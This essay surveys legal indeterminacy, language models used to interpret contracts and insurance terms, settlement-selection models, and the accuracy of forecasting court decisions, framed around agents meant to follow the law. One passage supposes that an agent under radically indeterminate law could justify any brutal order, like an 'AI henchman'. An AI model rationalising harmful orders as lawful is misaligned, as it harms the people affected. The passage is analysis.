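In one of the examples from Duncan Kennedy, a professor at Harvard, a customer promises to pay a builder extra for work the builder already has to do. A rule of contract law makes the promise unenforceable, because the builder gives nothing new in return. But a judge may decide that the two had implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price, and then the promise is binding. Kennedy said that the legal realists had seen such pairs of rules as a cover for the judge's real decision, which was whether one side had put improper pressure on the other.

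Other rules only look precise. Courts will undo a contract if both sides were mistaken about the "substance" of what they were trading, but not if the mistake concerned only a "quality" of it. Kennedy thought judges choose the label after deciding who should bear the loss. In 1976 he concluded only that any system of rules and exceptions contains some indeterminacy, and that the indeterminacy tends to grow.

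Mark Tushnet and Joseph Singer went further in the 1980s. Tushnet argued that earlier decisions can be read in many ways, so a judge who sincerely wants to follow precedent must first choose a reading. He thought that when one reading seems natural, it is because lawyers and judges share an outlook. Singer argued that judges need the law to look determinate so that they appear to be applying it rather than making it.

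The argument for radical indeterminacy works only if every rule has a counterrule that covers the same facts and nothing in the law ranks the two. Kennedy's examples don't show that every rule has a counterrule, because they come from parts of contract law that were already notorious. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least thirty-five, and no lawyer has a serious argument for letting a twenty-year-old take office. Tushnet and Singer could reply that shared conventions, rather than the words themselves, make this case easy. But if all lawyers share a convention for reading legal texts, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as part of the law.

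The law also ranks some rules above others. A later statute usually prevails over an earlier one, and a specific provision over a general one. These priorities don't resolve every conflict, but far too few conflicts remain to make every case open.

Some critical scholars argued instead from the theories behind the rules. Contract law, for example, is meant to serve both individual autonomy and the interests of the community, which conflict. Solum replied that people can disagree about why a rule exists and still agree on what it requires. Lawyers argue over whether courts should enforce promises that somebody has relied on, but it could still be clear how the doctrine applies. He conceded that when judges use a rule's purpose to apply it, disagreement about the purpose makes the results less certain.

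Solum also offered definitions that make the dispute more precise. The law is *determinate* for a case if a judge could square exactly one result with the legal materials, *indeterminate* if she could square every imaginable result with them, and *underdeterminate* if she could square some results but not others. (Read literally, the last definition also covers cases with only one acceptable result, but he evidently means cases with more than one.) The law in the builder's case is underdeterminate, because a judge might enforce the promise or refuse to, but she could not order the customer to give the builder his house. Solum argues that critical scholars often claimed indeterminacy when their evidence showed underdeterminacy.

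Brian Leiter thinks Solum makes far too much of this distinction. People who worry about whether judges have the right to decide hard cases will worry as soon as the law permits two results, because the judge then has to choose between them on other grounds. This is a good reply about the legitimacy of courts, but the distinction matters a great deal to an agent. Even if the law doesn't settle which of two methods of collecting a debt is legal, it may still forbid the other ten that the agent's user suggested.

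Some scholars still argue for radical indeterminacy. In *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Pi offers one theorem to prove that examples can never fix what a legal rule requires and another to prove the same about words. He concludes that neither precedents nor statutes limit which outcomes are legally correct in any dispute. This argument is so general that it seems to apply to chess as well, yet chess players agree on how a bishop moves. So it may bear more on the philosophy of rules than on law in particular.

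If radical indeterminacy were true, telling an agent to obey the law would give it no guidance. It could construct a legal justification for any order, however brutal, so it would have no more reason to refuse than an AI henchman. It could still predict judges, but it would be following their habits rather than the law, like the players in Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

### Predictable judges and open law

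Judges can be predictable even when the law permits more than one result. Pi accepts this, and thinks that any patterns in court decisions must have causes outside the law. The possible causes he considers include economic rationality, interest groups and social conditioning. Singer and Tushnet likewise attributed much of the regularity in decisions to judges' shared culture.

Leiter distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. The law is *rationally* indeterminate when the accepted legal reasons don't justify a single result, and *causally* indeterminate when they don't explain why the judge ruled as she did. Psychology or politics may explain such a ruling very well. Suppose a lease doesn't specify who must repair the roof, the law leaves the question open, and the local judge has ruled for the tenant in all twenty such cases. The next tenant can be quite confident of winning, although no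 legal reason required those rulings.

The law can also determine an answer in cases where a forecaster will do badly. A tax statute, for example, may have one correct application that takes forty steps to work out, so that tired judges make mistakes nobody can foresee. Ken Kress, another critic of radical indeterminacy, separated the question of whether a right answer exists from whether anyone can know it. An agent has to care about both, because a right answer it can't find gives it no guidance.

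This is why a forecasting record, good or poor, would not settle the dispute between Dworkin and the critical scholars. An agent's confidence in a forecast also should not count as confidence that the law is clear. The tenant's lawyer can be 95% sure of the ruling and still think the legal arguments are evenly balanced.

### Whether language models can do the interpreting

If hard cases have right answers, an agent might try to find them itself instead of predicting judges. Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, proposed something of this kind for contracts, a method that predicts what the parties meant rather than how a judge will rule. They took the actual agreements from well-known disputes and used language models to estimate what the words meant in context, measure how ambiguous a clause was, fill gaps, and work out how much a piece of outside evidence should change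 the reading. They argued that courts could use the method to estimate the parties' intentions cheaply and accurately, and that it could become the "new workhorse of contractual interpretation".

One of their cases was a prenuptial agreement that based the payment on how long the marriage had lasted when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model they used gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first". Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put the same question to a later model from the same company, which favored "first" by more than two to one. They also saw no good reason to treat the first model's figure of about 95% for "second" as the share of English speakers who would read the contract that way, since it was only the probability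 that this word would come next in one particular sentence.

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that because models train on so much everyday writing, they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance claims. An earlier study had asked more than 1,300 people whether the policy covered each loss. The researchers asked 15 models about each claim in nine wordings. One wording swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and another asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. Jonathan Choi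 had earlier found similar instability after rewording each of five contract questions 2,000 times.

The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the models look worse than they were. One wording contained a double negative that confuses people too, and some of the models were so small that they gave nearly the same answer to everything. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. With its best wording, it matched the human majority on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no.

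All these models are now old. In the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman described his 2023 and 2024 experiments as "many generations ago". The tests are a good reason to reword a question several times before trusting any model's answer, but they don't show how stable current models are. They also concern what ordinary people take words to mean, which is only one thing a court considers.

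Asking a model whether a trampoline counts as landscaping assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) questions the first, so a better model would not remove its objection. "Landscaping" can reasonably mean changing how land looks or maintaining its natural features, among other things. A judge would compare these readings and defend a choice in public, where others could criticise or appeal it. A model that simply answers "yes" adopts one reading without showing that there were others. The paper argues that agreement among all models might be even worse, because it would look like proof that only one reading was possible.

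This objection is strongest if Hart is right about open texture. If Dworkin is right, the trampoline question may well have one answer, and the objection is then only that the model gave no adequate reasons for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a remedy from content moderation. The system applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case and sends the case to a human if the verdicts differ. A law-following agent could do this with a statute, although the verdicts might differ because the model is weak rather than because the law is unclear.

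Caputo suggests that an AI with a very large memory and endless patience might be something like Dworkin's Hercules. He compares Dworkin's test of fit to pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text, and the test of justification to the later training that teaches it to prefer some answers over others. His main example of the later training is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles.

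Caputo admits that the comparison between Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, and a model in pretraining is loose. Hercules rejects a reading that states no principle of justice, even if it fits the cases, while a model absorbs whatever patterns its data contain. Those patterns favour majority views, but Dworkin wanted judges to resist the majority when minority rights were at stake. Caputo therefore proposes giving models higher-order principles for cases where values conflict, and worked examples of what words like "just" require. In early 2026, Kolt and colleagues thought AI systems could not yet do this kind of moral reasoning well, but expected them to improve.

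Even a very capable Hercules would be hard to check. Developers can check an agent's forecasts against later rulings, but not its judgments about the best reading of the law, because rulings show only what judges decided. In *Contract MadLibs*, a post about a new draft on using AI to fill gaps in contracts, Hoffman acknowledges a common suspicion that AI outputs are very plausible but that "you can't quite ever know if they are right". If a model's answer today matched Judge Gray's view that Elmer should inherit, its developer could show that the answer differed from that of New York's highest court, but would need a moral argument to show that it was wrong.

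## How much of the law is settled

Scholars who argue about gaps in the law take most of their examples from court decisions, which are a poor place to look for settled law. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Easy Cases* (1985) that people rarely litigate when both sides know what the law requires, so few easy cases appear in those decisions. Executors hand over property under ordinary wills every day without asking a judge, whereas Elmer Palmer's inheritance reached New York's highest court because he had poisoned his grandfather.

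Court decisions can make the law look much less settled than it is, through a selection effect: doubtful cases are more likely to reach court. As an invented example, suppose landlords and tenants sign a million leases, and 1% of these raise a question on which competent lawyers would disagree. If 2% of those 10,000 doubtful leases end up in court, compared with one in 10,000 of the clear ones, judges hear 200 hard cases and 99 easy ones. Someone who read only the decisions would think that two-thirds of leases raise hard questions, though only 1% do.

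Litigated cases can also distort the rules courts make from them. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* argued that a judge concentrates on the dispute in front of her, although her ruling will govern many later events that may be quite different. Holmes had complained that "great cases like hard cases make bad law", but thought ordinary cases were a good basis for making law. Schauer suspected that ordinary cases distort the law too. If he is right, a forecaster often has to guess how far a rule made for unusual facts extends to ordinary conduct.

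### Why lopsided disputes settle

George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed the best-known model of which disputes go to trial and which settle in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). To "settle" a dispute here means to end it by agreement, usually for a payment, which leaves the law unchanged. As Klerman and Lee explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, the model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the dispute lies. The plaintiff wins if the dispute lies at or to the right of a fixed point, and otherwise loses.

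Both sides know where that point is, but each sees the position of their own dispute only roughly, with an error that follows a bell curve. From this rough view each side estimates the chance that the plaintiff would win. Call the plaintiff's estimate *p* and the defendant's estimate of the same event *d*. Let *J* be the amount at stake, *C* the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and *S* their combined cost of settling. The dispute goes to trial when

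*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*.

In words, the plaintiff has to be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh what both would save by settling.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $2,500 on settling. The right-hand side is then $25,000 / $100,000, or 25 percentage points. In a close dispute, the plaintiff might think the facts lie exactly on the legal standard, which gives her a 50% chance of winning. The defendant sees the facts as one standard deviation more favourable to him, so he puts her chance at 16%. She expects $50,000 from a judgment, or $35,000 after paying for the trial, so she needs a settlement of at least $37,500 to cover the cost of settling as well. He expects a trial to cost him $31,000 in all, so he will offer at most $28,500, which leaves him $2,500 to pay for settling. No amount is acceptable to both of them, so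 they go to trial.

If the defendant was plainly careless, the two sides' views of the facts differ by as much as before, but both lie far beyond the legal standard. The plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 99.9% and the defendant puts it at 97.8%. She will accept $87,400 and he will pay up to $110,300, so a wide range of settlements would suit them both. If the facts favoured the defendant just as strongly, the plaintiff would expect to recover only about $2,200 from a trial costing $15,000, and would probably never sue.

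The parties in this model are certain about the law but disagree about the facts, such as how careful the defendant was. The mathematics depends only on the distance between the facts and the standard, so uncertainty about where the standard lies would have the same effect. A court could therefore have a docket full of close cases even if the law in most of them was settled.

A larger amount at stake also makes settlement less likely. If the amount rises to $1 million while the costs stay the same, the threshold falls to 2.5 points, and even the lopsided dispute, with its gap of 2.1 points, only just settles. The result changes again if one side has more to lose. Suppose the defendant in the close dispute is a company that would lose $200,000 from an adverse ruling, because other customers would rely on it. The company will now pay up to $44,500, which is more than the $37,500 minimum the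 plaintiff would accept. It can therefore settle the cases that might have produced a ruling against it, which leaves the legal question open for everyone else.

Klerman and Lee find that nearly all models of litigation imply the central claim of Priest and Klein's model, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, and that a large body of evidence confirms it. Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win close to half of all trials whatever the legal standard, because tried cases would cluster around that standard. This is the model's most famous prediction, but most other models do not support it, and the evidence for it is modest. Klerman and Lee also question the assumption that parties always settle when a deal would benefit both.

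### Judges' estimates and the model's

Many judges say that only about a tenth of their cases are hard. If the selection model is right, easy cases should drop out before trial, and certainly before appeal, leaving mainly hard ones.

Judges have some reason to give a low figure, because they may have to make law in hard cases and many are reluctant to admit it. But the model may also overstate how well settlement removes easy cases. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which lawyers and their clients were overconfident about their own cases. A plaintiff who is sure of winning a hopeless claim will reject a sensible offer. Some disputes also leave little room for compromise, such as an asylum applicant's case against deportation, where so much is at stake that even a small chance of winning may justify an appeal.

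It is therefore quite possible that hard cases are much more common in court than outside it, and that most cases in court are still easy. We can't determine the share of hard cases from either the model or the judges' impressions.

### Disagreement between judges

Dissents are an imperfect measure of how much of the law is unsettled. If judges on the same panel disagree about a case, the law presumably didn't make the answer obvious, but a judge can also dissent in an easy case because she has made a mistake. And three judges with a similar outlook can agree about a case that would have divided other competent lawyers.

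Judges also sometimes disagree without dissenting. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, call this "dissent aversion" and explain it by what a judge gains and loses by dissenting. They found that a dissent makes the majority's opinion longer, which means more work for colleagues, and that later courts rarely cite dissents. In both the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court, judges dissented less often when caseloads were heavier. Appeals court judges also dissented more often in circuits that were larger or more ideologically diverse. Epstein and colleagues think judges have more to lose by dissenting in a small circuit because they have to keep working with the same few people.

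Two circuits could have the same share of hard cases but quite different dissent rates. An agent that treated unanimous decisions as a sign of clear law would tend to find the law clearer in circuits with busier judges.

The gap between the voting records of Democratic and Republican appointees doesn't show how often they would disagree about the same case. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the law professor Joshua Fischman imagines two judges who would each rule for plaintiffs in half of the same set of cases. The gap between them is zero, but they might agree about every case or about none. If one judge votes for the liberal side in a share *a* of cases and another in a share *b*, they must disagree in at least |*a* − *b*| of them. They can disagree in at most *a* + *b* or 2 − *a* − *b*, whichever is smaller. In the Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms,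 Justice Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side in 29% of cases and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases.

Anyone can look up the true figure for Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases, but not for judges who sit alone, because only one of them decides each case. If a court assigns cases at random, though, each judge's record is a fair estimate of how she would have decided all the cases, so the limits still apply.

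Disagreement among judges does not necessarily mean that the law is open. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly but in the same way, so they are perfectly consistent. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but makes fewer errors.

He therefore estimates hard cases and errors together. He assumes only that reasonable judges should not disagree about an easy case, so when two judges do, at least one has made a clear error. Suppose one immigration judge would grant 30% of asylum claims and another would grant 60% of the same claims. They must disagree in at least 30% of cases. If no cases are hard, every disagreement involves an error, so the judges' average error rate is at least 15%. If 10% of cases are hard, these can account for a third of the disagreements, and the average error rate is at least 10%. If 30%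 are hard, both judges may have made no errors. Plotting the minimum average error rate against the share of hard cases gives a curve, and any combination below it is impossible.

*How Many Cases Are Easy?* (Fischman, 2021) applied this approach to appeals. It found that judges in Ninth Circuit asylum appeals disagreed so much that there had to be many hard cases, many clear errors, or both. In labour and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the judges' votes were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors.

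The D.C. result is consistent with the judges' estimate that one case in ten is hard, but does not confirm it. The same votes would also fit a much larger share of hard cases if the judges happened to agree about most of them. The asylum result is more informative because it shows that hard cases and clear errors cannot both have been rare in that court. An agent advising an asylum applicant would therefore have reason to doubt its forecast, since it would face open law, unreliable judges or some of both.

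Another approach is to ask judges to rate the difficulty of particular cases. *Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty* (Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia, 2026) does this for appellate cases, and Lera and colleagues cite it as evidence that difficulty varies systematically from case to case. Ratings can identify a hard case even when the panel decided it unanimously. But a judge might call a case difficult because it was laborious rather than open, like the forty-step tax question. A judge who dislikes admitting that she makes law might also call an open question easy.

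### Forecasting a hundred thousand lawsuits

Most of this evidence comes from appeals, while most disputes never get that far. Lera and colleagues looked at ordinary lawsuits instead. They took a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. They asked how well a computer could forecast the outcome from what was in the court record at the time. (Stiglitz had recently used forecasts to test for selection at the Supreme Court.)

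Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and the other 34% settled. A language model read each document and answered a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the plaintiff wanted and which motions were pending. The researchers then found the earlier cases with the most similar documents and recorded how often plaintiffs had won them. They added the past records of the judge and the law firms. They trained a statistical model on the oldest 80% of cases and used it to forecast the outcomes of the newest 20%, making a new forecast at every filing. Its inputs excluded the document that recorded the outcome and anything else filed on or after that date.

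The model got 61% of its forecasts right. Always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome among the newer cases, would have been right 45% of the time. When the model gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a loss a probability that high, it was right 95% of the time. But it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

The 61% probably understates how predictable the typical case is. It is calculated over forecasts rather than cases, so a lawsuit with thirty filings counts thirty times, and Lera and colleagues found that hard cases last longer. They also class a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the record shows only that the court dismissed the case, which makes some correct forecasts look wrong.

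To compare disputes, the researchers measured how widely each forecast spread its probability over the three outcomes. They used entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. Entropy is zero if the forecast is certain and about 1.10 if all three outcomes are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, close to the average they found.

Disputes about property and real estate, intellectual property, and business and corporate law were the hardest to forecast. Tort cases, in which someone sues over an injury or other harm, were by far the easiest. Federal cases were harder than state cases, and cases with a company on either side were harder than those between individuals. These differences and a few others, including how long the case had been running and how similar cases had ended, account for 35% of the variation in uncertainty. An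 agent doing commercial work for companies would therefore spend much of its time in the areas where this model did worst.

More information helped least in the cases that were hardest to predict. A simpler model, which used only basic facts such as the type of case and parties, was right 58% of the time. The full model, which also used similar earlier cases, the text of the filings, and the records of judges and law firms, did three percentage points better. When the two models made different predictions about the most predictable cases, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the least predictable group, the simpler model did slightly better. Among cases of similar length, forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on.

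This is to be expected if the law leaves some disputes open, but it would also happen if outcomes depended on private documents or on how a witness performs at trial. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The uncertainty they measure combines doubt about the law with doubt about the facts and about whether the parties will settle. An agent that only needs to predict what a court would hold on given facts might do better or worse than 61%.

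The results also complicate the Priest-Klein account. If lopsided disputes settle, the most predictable cases should have the highest settlement rate. Only about a quarter of the filings with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to middling levels of uncertainty and about a third at the highest. Part of this pattern follows from using entropy to measure uncertainty, because a near-certain forecast is usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases also end without a real contest. A defendant who is bound to lose may not turn up, and a judge may quickly dismiss a plainly weak claim. So some easy cases do reach court, as judges say, though they may take little of a judge's time.

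### Silence and one-sided cases

All of these measures start from cases that somebody brought, so they cannot show how often everyday conduct raises a doubtful legal question. That is the rate at which an agent doing everyday work would meet such questions, and Schauer's point suggests that it is much lower than the share of court cases that are hard.

The law can be unclear even when nobody has sued over it. Suppose a company charges each customer a $40 fee that may be illegal. No customer will spend $15,000 on a lawsuit to recover $40, even if she is fairly sure she would win. Unless customers can sue together or a regulator steps in, the question could stay open for decades. An agent that finds no decisions on a point therefore needs to ask whether anybody would have found it worth suing.

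Lera and colleagues treat the share of near-certain forecasts as a minimum for the share of legally easy cases. That seems too strong, because outcomes can be predictable where the law is open, as with the judge who always ruled for tenants over roof repairs. The researchers note that large companies bring many of the routine claims in state courts against people without lawyers, and that some outcomes may be predictable because of who the parties are. This cannot explain all their results, since cases with corporate parties were harder to forecast on average. But suppose a debt collector sues 1,000 people over a late fee of doubtful legality, and 970 of them never respond. A forecaster can be 97% sure that the collector will win the next case, even if no judge has ever considered whether the fee is legal.

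## How accurately court decisions can be forecast

A forecaster can be right about most US Supreme Court cases without knowing any law, by always predicting that the Court will reverse the lower court. The Court chooses which cases to hear, and it tends to pick decisions that the justices think may be wrong. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) examined 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of them, so predicting reversal every time would have been right 73% of the time. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the petitioner, the side that asked the Court to take the case, has historically won at least 66% of the time. A forecasting method has to beat figures like these before its accuracy is good evidence of skill.

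### Scoring a forecaster

Accuracy counts a correct 51% forecast the same as a correct 99% one, although an agent deciding whether to act would treat them very differently. Calibration takes confidence into account, so about 70% of a calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true. But a calibrated forecaster may still be no help in telling which cases the Court will reverse. If the Court reverses three cases in four, someone who forecasts a 75% chance of reversal every time is perfectly calibrated.

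The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises both faults. For each case, take the forecast probability of reversal, *p*, and subtract *y*, which is 1 if the Court reversed and 0 if it did not. Square the result, and average over all *N* cases:

(1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is a perfect score. Suppose the Court reverses in the first three of four cases and upholds the lower court in the last.

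| Forecaster | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 (upheld) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.250 |
| Always gives the average | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Tells cases apart | 90% | 80% | 70% | 40% | 100% | 0.075 |

The first two forecasters are equally accurate, but the second is penalized less for the fourth case because it never claimed to be certain. If the third forecaster had wrongly said 95% in that case, its score would have been 0.26, the worst of the three instead of the best. Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters predict the same cases, because easy cases lower everyone's score.

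### Experts, statistical models and crowds

Theodore Ruger and three colleagues tested a statistical model against legal experts in forecasting the Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term, and published the results in 2004. As Stiglitz recounts, the model used only six facts about each case: the circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner had made a constitutional claim. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast cases in their own fields before oral argument. The model got 75% of cases right and the experts 59%. Letting the experts vote on each case raised their figure to 66%.

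The model and the experts predicted individual justices' votes about equally well, at 67% to 68%. Feldman explains that a forecaster can get most votes right but miss the pivotal ones, and in a 5–4 case a single wrong vote can change the predicted winner. The experts' 59% on case outcomes is still very poor. If the Court reversed at close to its usual rate that term, they would have done better by guessing reversal every time. By the same comparison, the model's 75% was good but not remarkable.

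Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) extended this work to decisions from 1816 to 2015, always training their model on earlier years to forecast later ones. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes. According to their abstract, as quoted by Best Practice AI, the model beat a simple guessing rule, tuned with hindsight, by nearly 5% over the past century. However, the model's inputs included the date of the decision, which nobody knows in advance. In 2019 another team predicted 74% of cases correctly by adding information from oral argument. But they divided cases at random into training and test sets, so their model could learn how the court tended to rule in a given term from other cases in that term.

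Blackman also runs FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to forecast the justices' votes. He launched it in 2009, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS is now in session* (2025) announced its 17th season. In the 2024 term, the crowd predicted about 80% of votes and 76% of cases correctly. Players can read the commentary and wait until just before the ruling to make their final forecasts.

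In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Traders wagered more than $10 million on whether the Supreme Court would uphold President Trump's emergency tariffs. On the morning of oral argument, the price implied about a 40% chance that the government would win. It fell to about 25% after the argument, though it had barely moved when the parties filed their briefs. The government lost in February 2026, but a loss was the likelier result at either price, so the outcome is almost no evidence of whether 25% was accurate.

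### A model trained on fifteen years of cases

Stiglitz tried to make more accurate forecasts than both the older models and the crowd. He trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on the justices' votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms and kept the 2024 term for testing. The full data set covers about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. For each case, the model received information drawn from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, including how often and how critically each justice questioned each side. It received no news reports or commentary.

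The model gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Stiglitz then simulated each case 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together. He used the share of simulations with a majority for reversal as the forecast for the case. He also ran two of the older methods on the same term.

| Method, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reversed" | 65% | 73% |
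| Ruger's method | 68% | 72% |
| Katz's method, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |

The model's 82% is 46 cases out of 56, five more than always guessing reversal would have got right. The model forecast that the Court would uphold the lower court in only nine cases, and was right about seven of them. If it were no better than always guessing reversal, it would still get at least seven of nine such forecasts right about one time in eleven. So the result is encouraging but far from conclusive, and Stiglitz himself urges caution about the number of cases. The crowd's deficit of six percentage points is only three or four cases.

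The calibration looks good for votes, where the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. The Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the 0.17 with the 0.35 that a forecaster would score by always being certain of reversal, but that is a weak baseline. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the term's average, would have scored 0.23, and the same approach would have scored 0.20 for cases. The model improved on these scores by about a quarter for votes and a little under a fifth for cases.

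The model often erred when the Court upheld the lower court, missing eight of those 15 cases, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz thinks it predicts reversal by default when it finds only weak signals. That is a sensible way to score well, but the justices may have found the law fairly clear in some of those unanimous cases, and an agent would want to recognise such cases.

The results also varied by subject. The model was right in 11 of 12 cases about judicial power and all 8 about civil rights, but in only 12 of 16 about economic activity and 6 of 10 about criminal procedure. These samples are too small to rank the subjects, since two more correct forecasts in criminal procedure would have put it ahead of economic activity. Stiglitz notes that criminal defendants, because their liberty is at stake, may pursue weak claims that a company would drop, which would make criminal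 law look less predictable than it is.

Stiglitz suggests using predictability to measure how well an area of law guides people's conduct, but one of his findings counts against this. The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, compared with about 67% of those decided from March to May. The Court tends to release its most controversial decisions in June, and he thinks they were easy to forecast because they followed familiar ideological and other divisions. A citizen who read only the statutes and precedents might have been very unsure how the Court would rule in those cases.

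Stiglitz also used the forecasts to test Priest and Klein's selection hypothesis, that lopsided disputes settle and close ones reach court. Earlier tests relied on how often each side won. A 50% win rate fits the hypothesis, but would also arise if half the cases were hopeless and half were certain to succeed. Stiglitz used the probability his model gave each case before the ruling. Most of these probabilities were fairly close to the average of 65%, and very few cases looked certain for either side. He concludes that the results largely support the hypothesis, and that the average is above 50% because the Court prefers to take cases it may reverse.

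That conclusion seems too quick, because a model with little information about a case will also give a probability near the average. A weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance every day and be well calibrated, while a colleague with a radar may be nearly certain whether it will rain. The parties to a lawsuit may likewise have much more information than the model. Stiglitz proposes a better test, comparing forecasts for cases that reached the Supreme Court with forecasts for cases that ended in the appeals courts. A gap between the two groups would be harder to attribute to the model's lack of information, which affects both.

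### Language models without special training

General-purpose language models can forecast cases without training on the justices' votes. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues (2026) in which several such models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of cases in the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd did that year.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, are more skeptical of such figures. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their accuracy on votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

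A forecasting model can score well on a case for the wrong reason. Suppose it predicts that six conservative justices will outvote three liberals, but the Court rules unanimously for the same side because of a missed deadline. The model gets the winner and six of the nine votes right.

The newest models may well do better than the four that Stillwell and Harrington tested, which date from 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models are about six months behind.

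Some of the publicity around legal forecasting rests on single cases. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police had used a geofence warrant, which demands data about every phone near a crime scene. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) gave the case materials to three commercial legal AI products, and all three forecast a reversal. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search, as he had argued. The products' forecasts were closer to the outcome than the press report was, but the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so reversal was the best guess even without reading the case.

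*The Economist* has a forecaster, SCOTUSbot, that imitates each justice using their votes, speeches and writings. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete with it. The magazine calls two earlier versions "reasonably accurate" in *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. The bot also correctly forecast that Trump would lose the birthright citizenship case, but a newspaper analysis had already rated his chances as extremely low. Brier scores for the bot and its human competitors on the same questions would be much better evidence of its accuracy.

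### Why test scores can be too high

Researchers can rarely get the documents that lawyers and judges had before a ruling, so many studies "forecast" cases from the published judgment. Judges write judgments to justify a result, so the wording can reveal it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. Their models used short summaries of the facts, which a language model had extracted from the judgments with instructions to leave out the result. Human reviewers still found hints of the result in about a quarter of the claims they checked.

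The researchers then used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". These were 4% of the phrases their main model used. A model given only these phrases did better than law PhD students who specialised in employment law and had the full summaries.

Removing the phrases before training barely changed the main model's score. Watson and colleagues infer that the judgments also contain useful information that doesn't depend on such hints. They may be right, but the list of phrases was rough, so many hints probably remained. A law professor who checked a sample of the phrases agreed with the language model's labels only 53% of the time. Even without telltale phrases, a summary still reflects which facts the judge, who knew the result, chose to mention.

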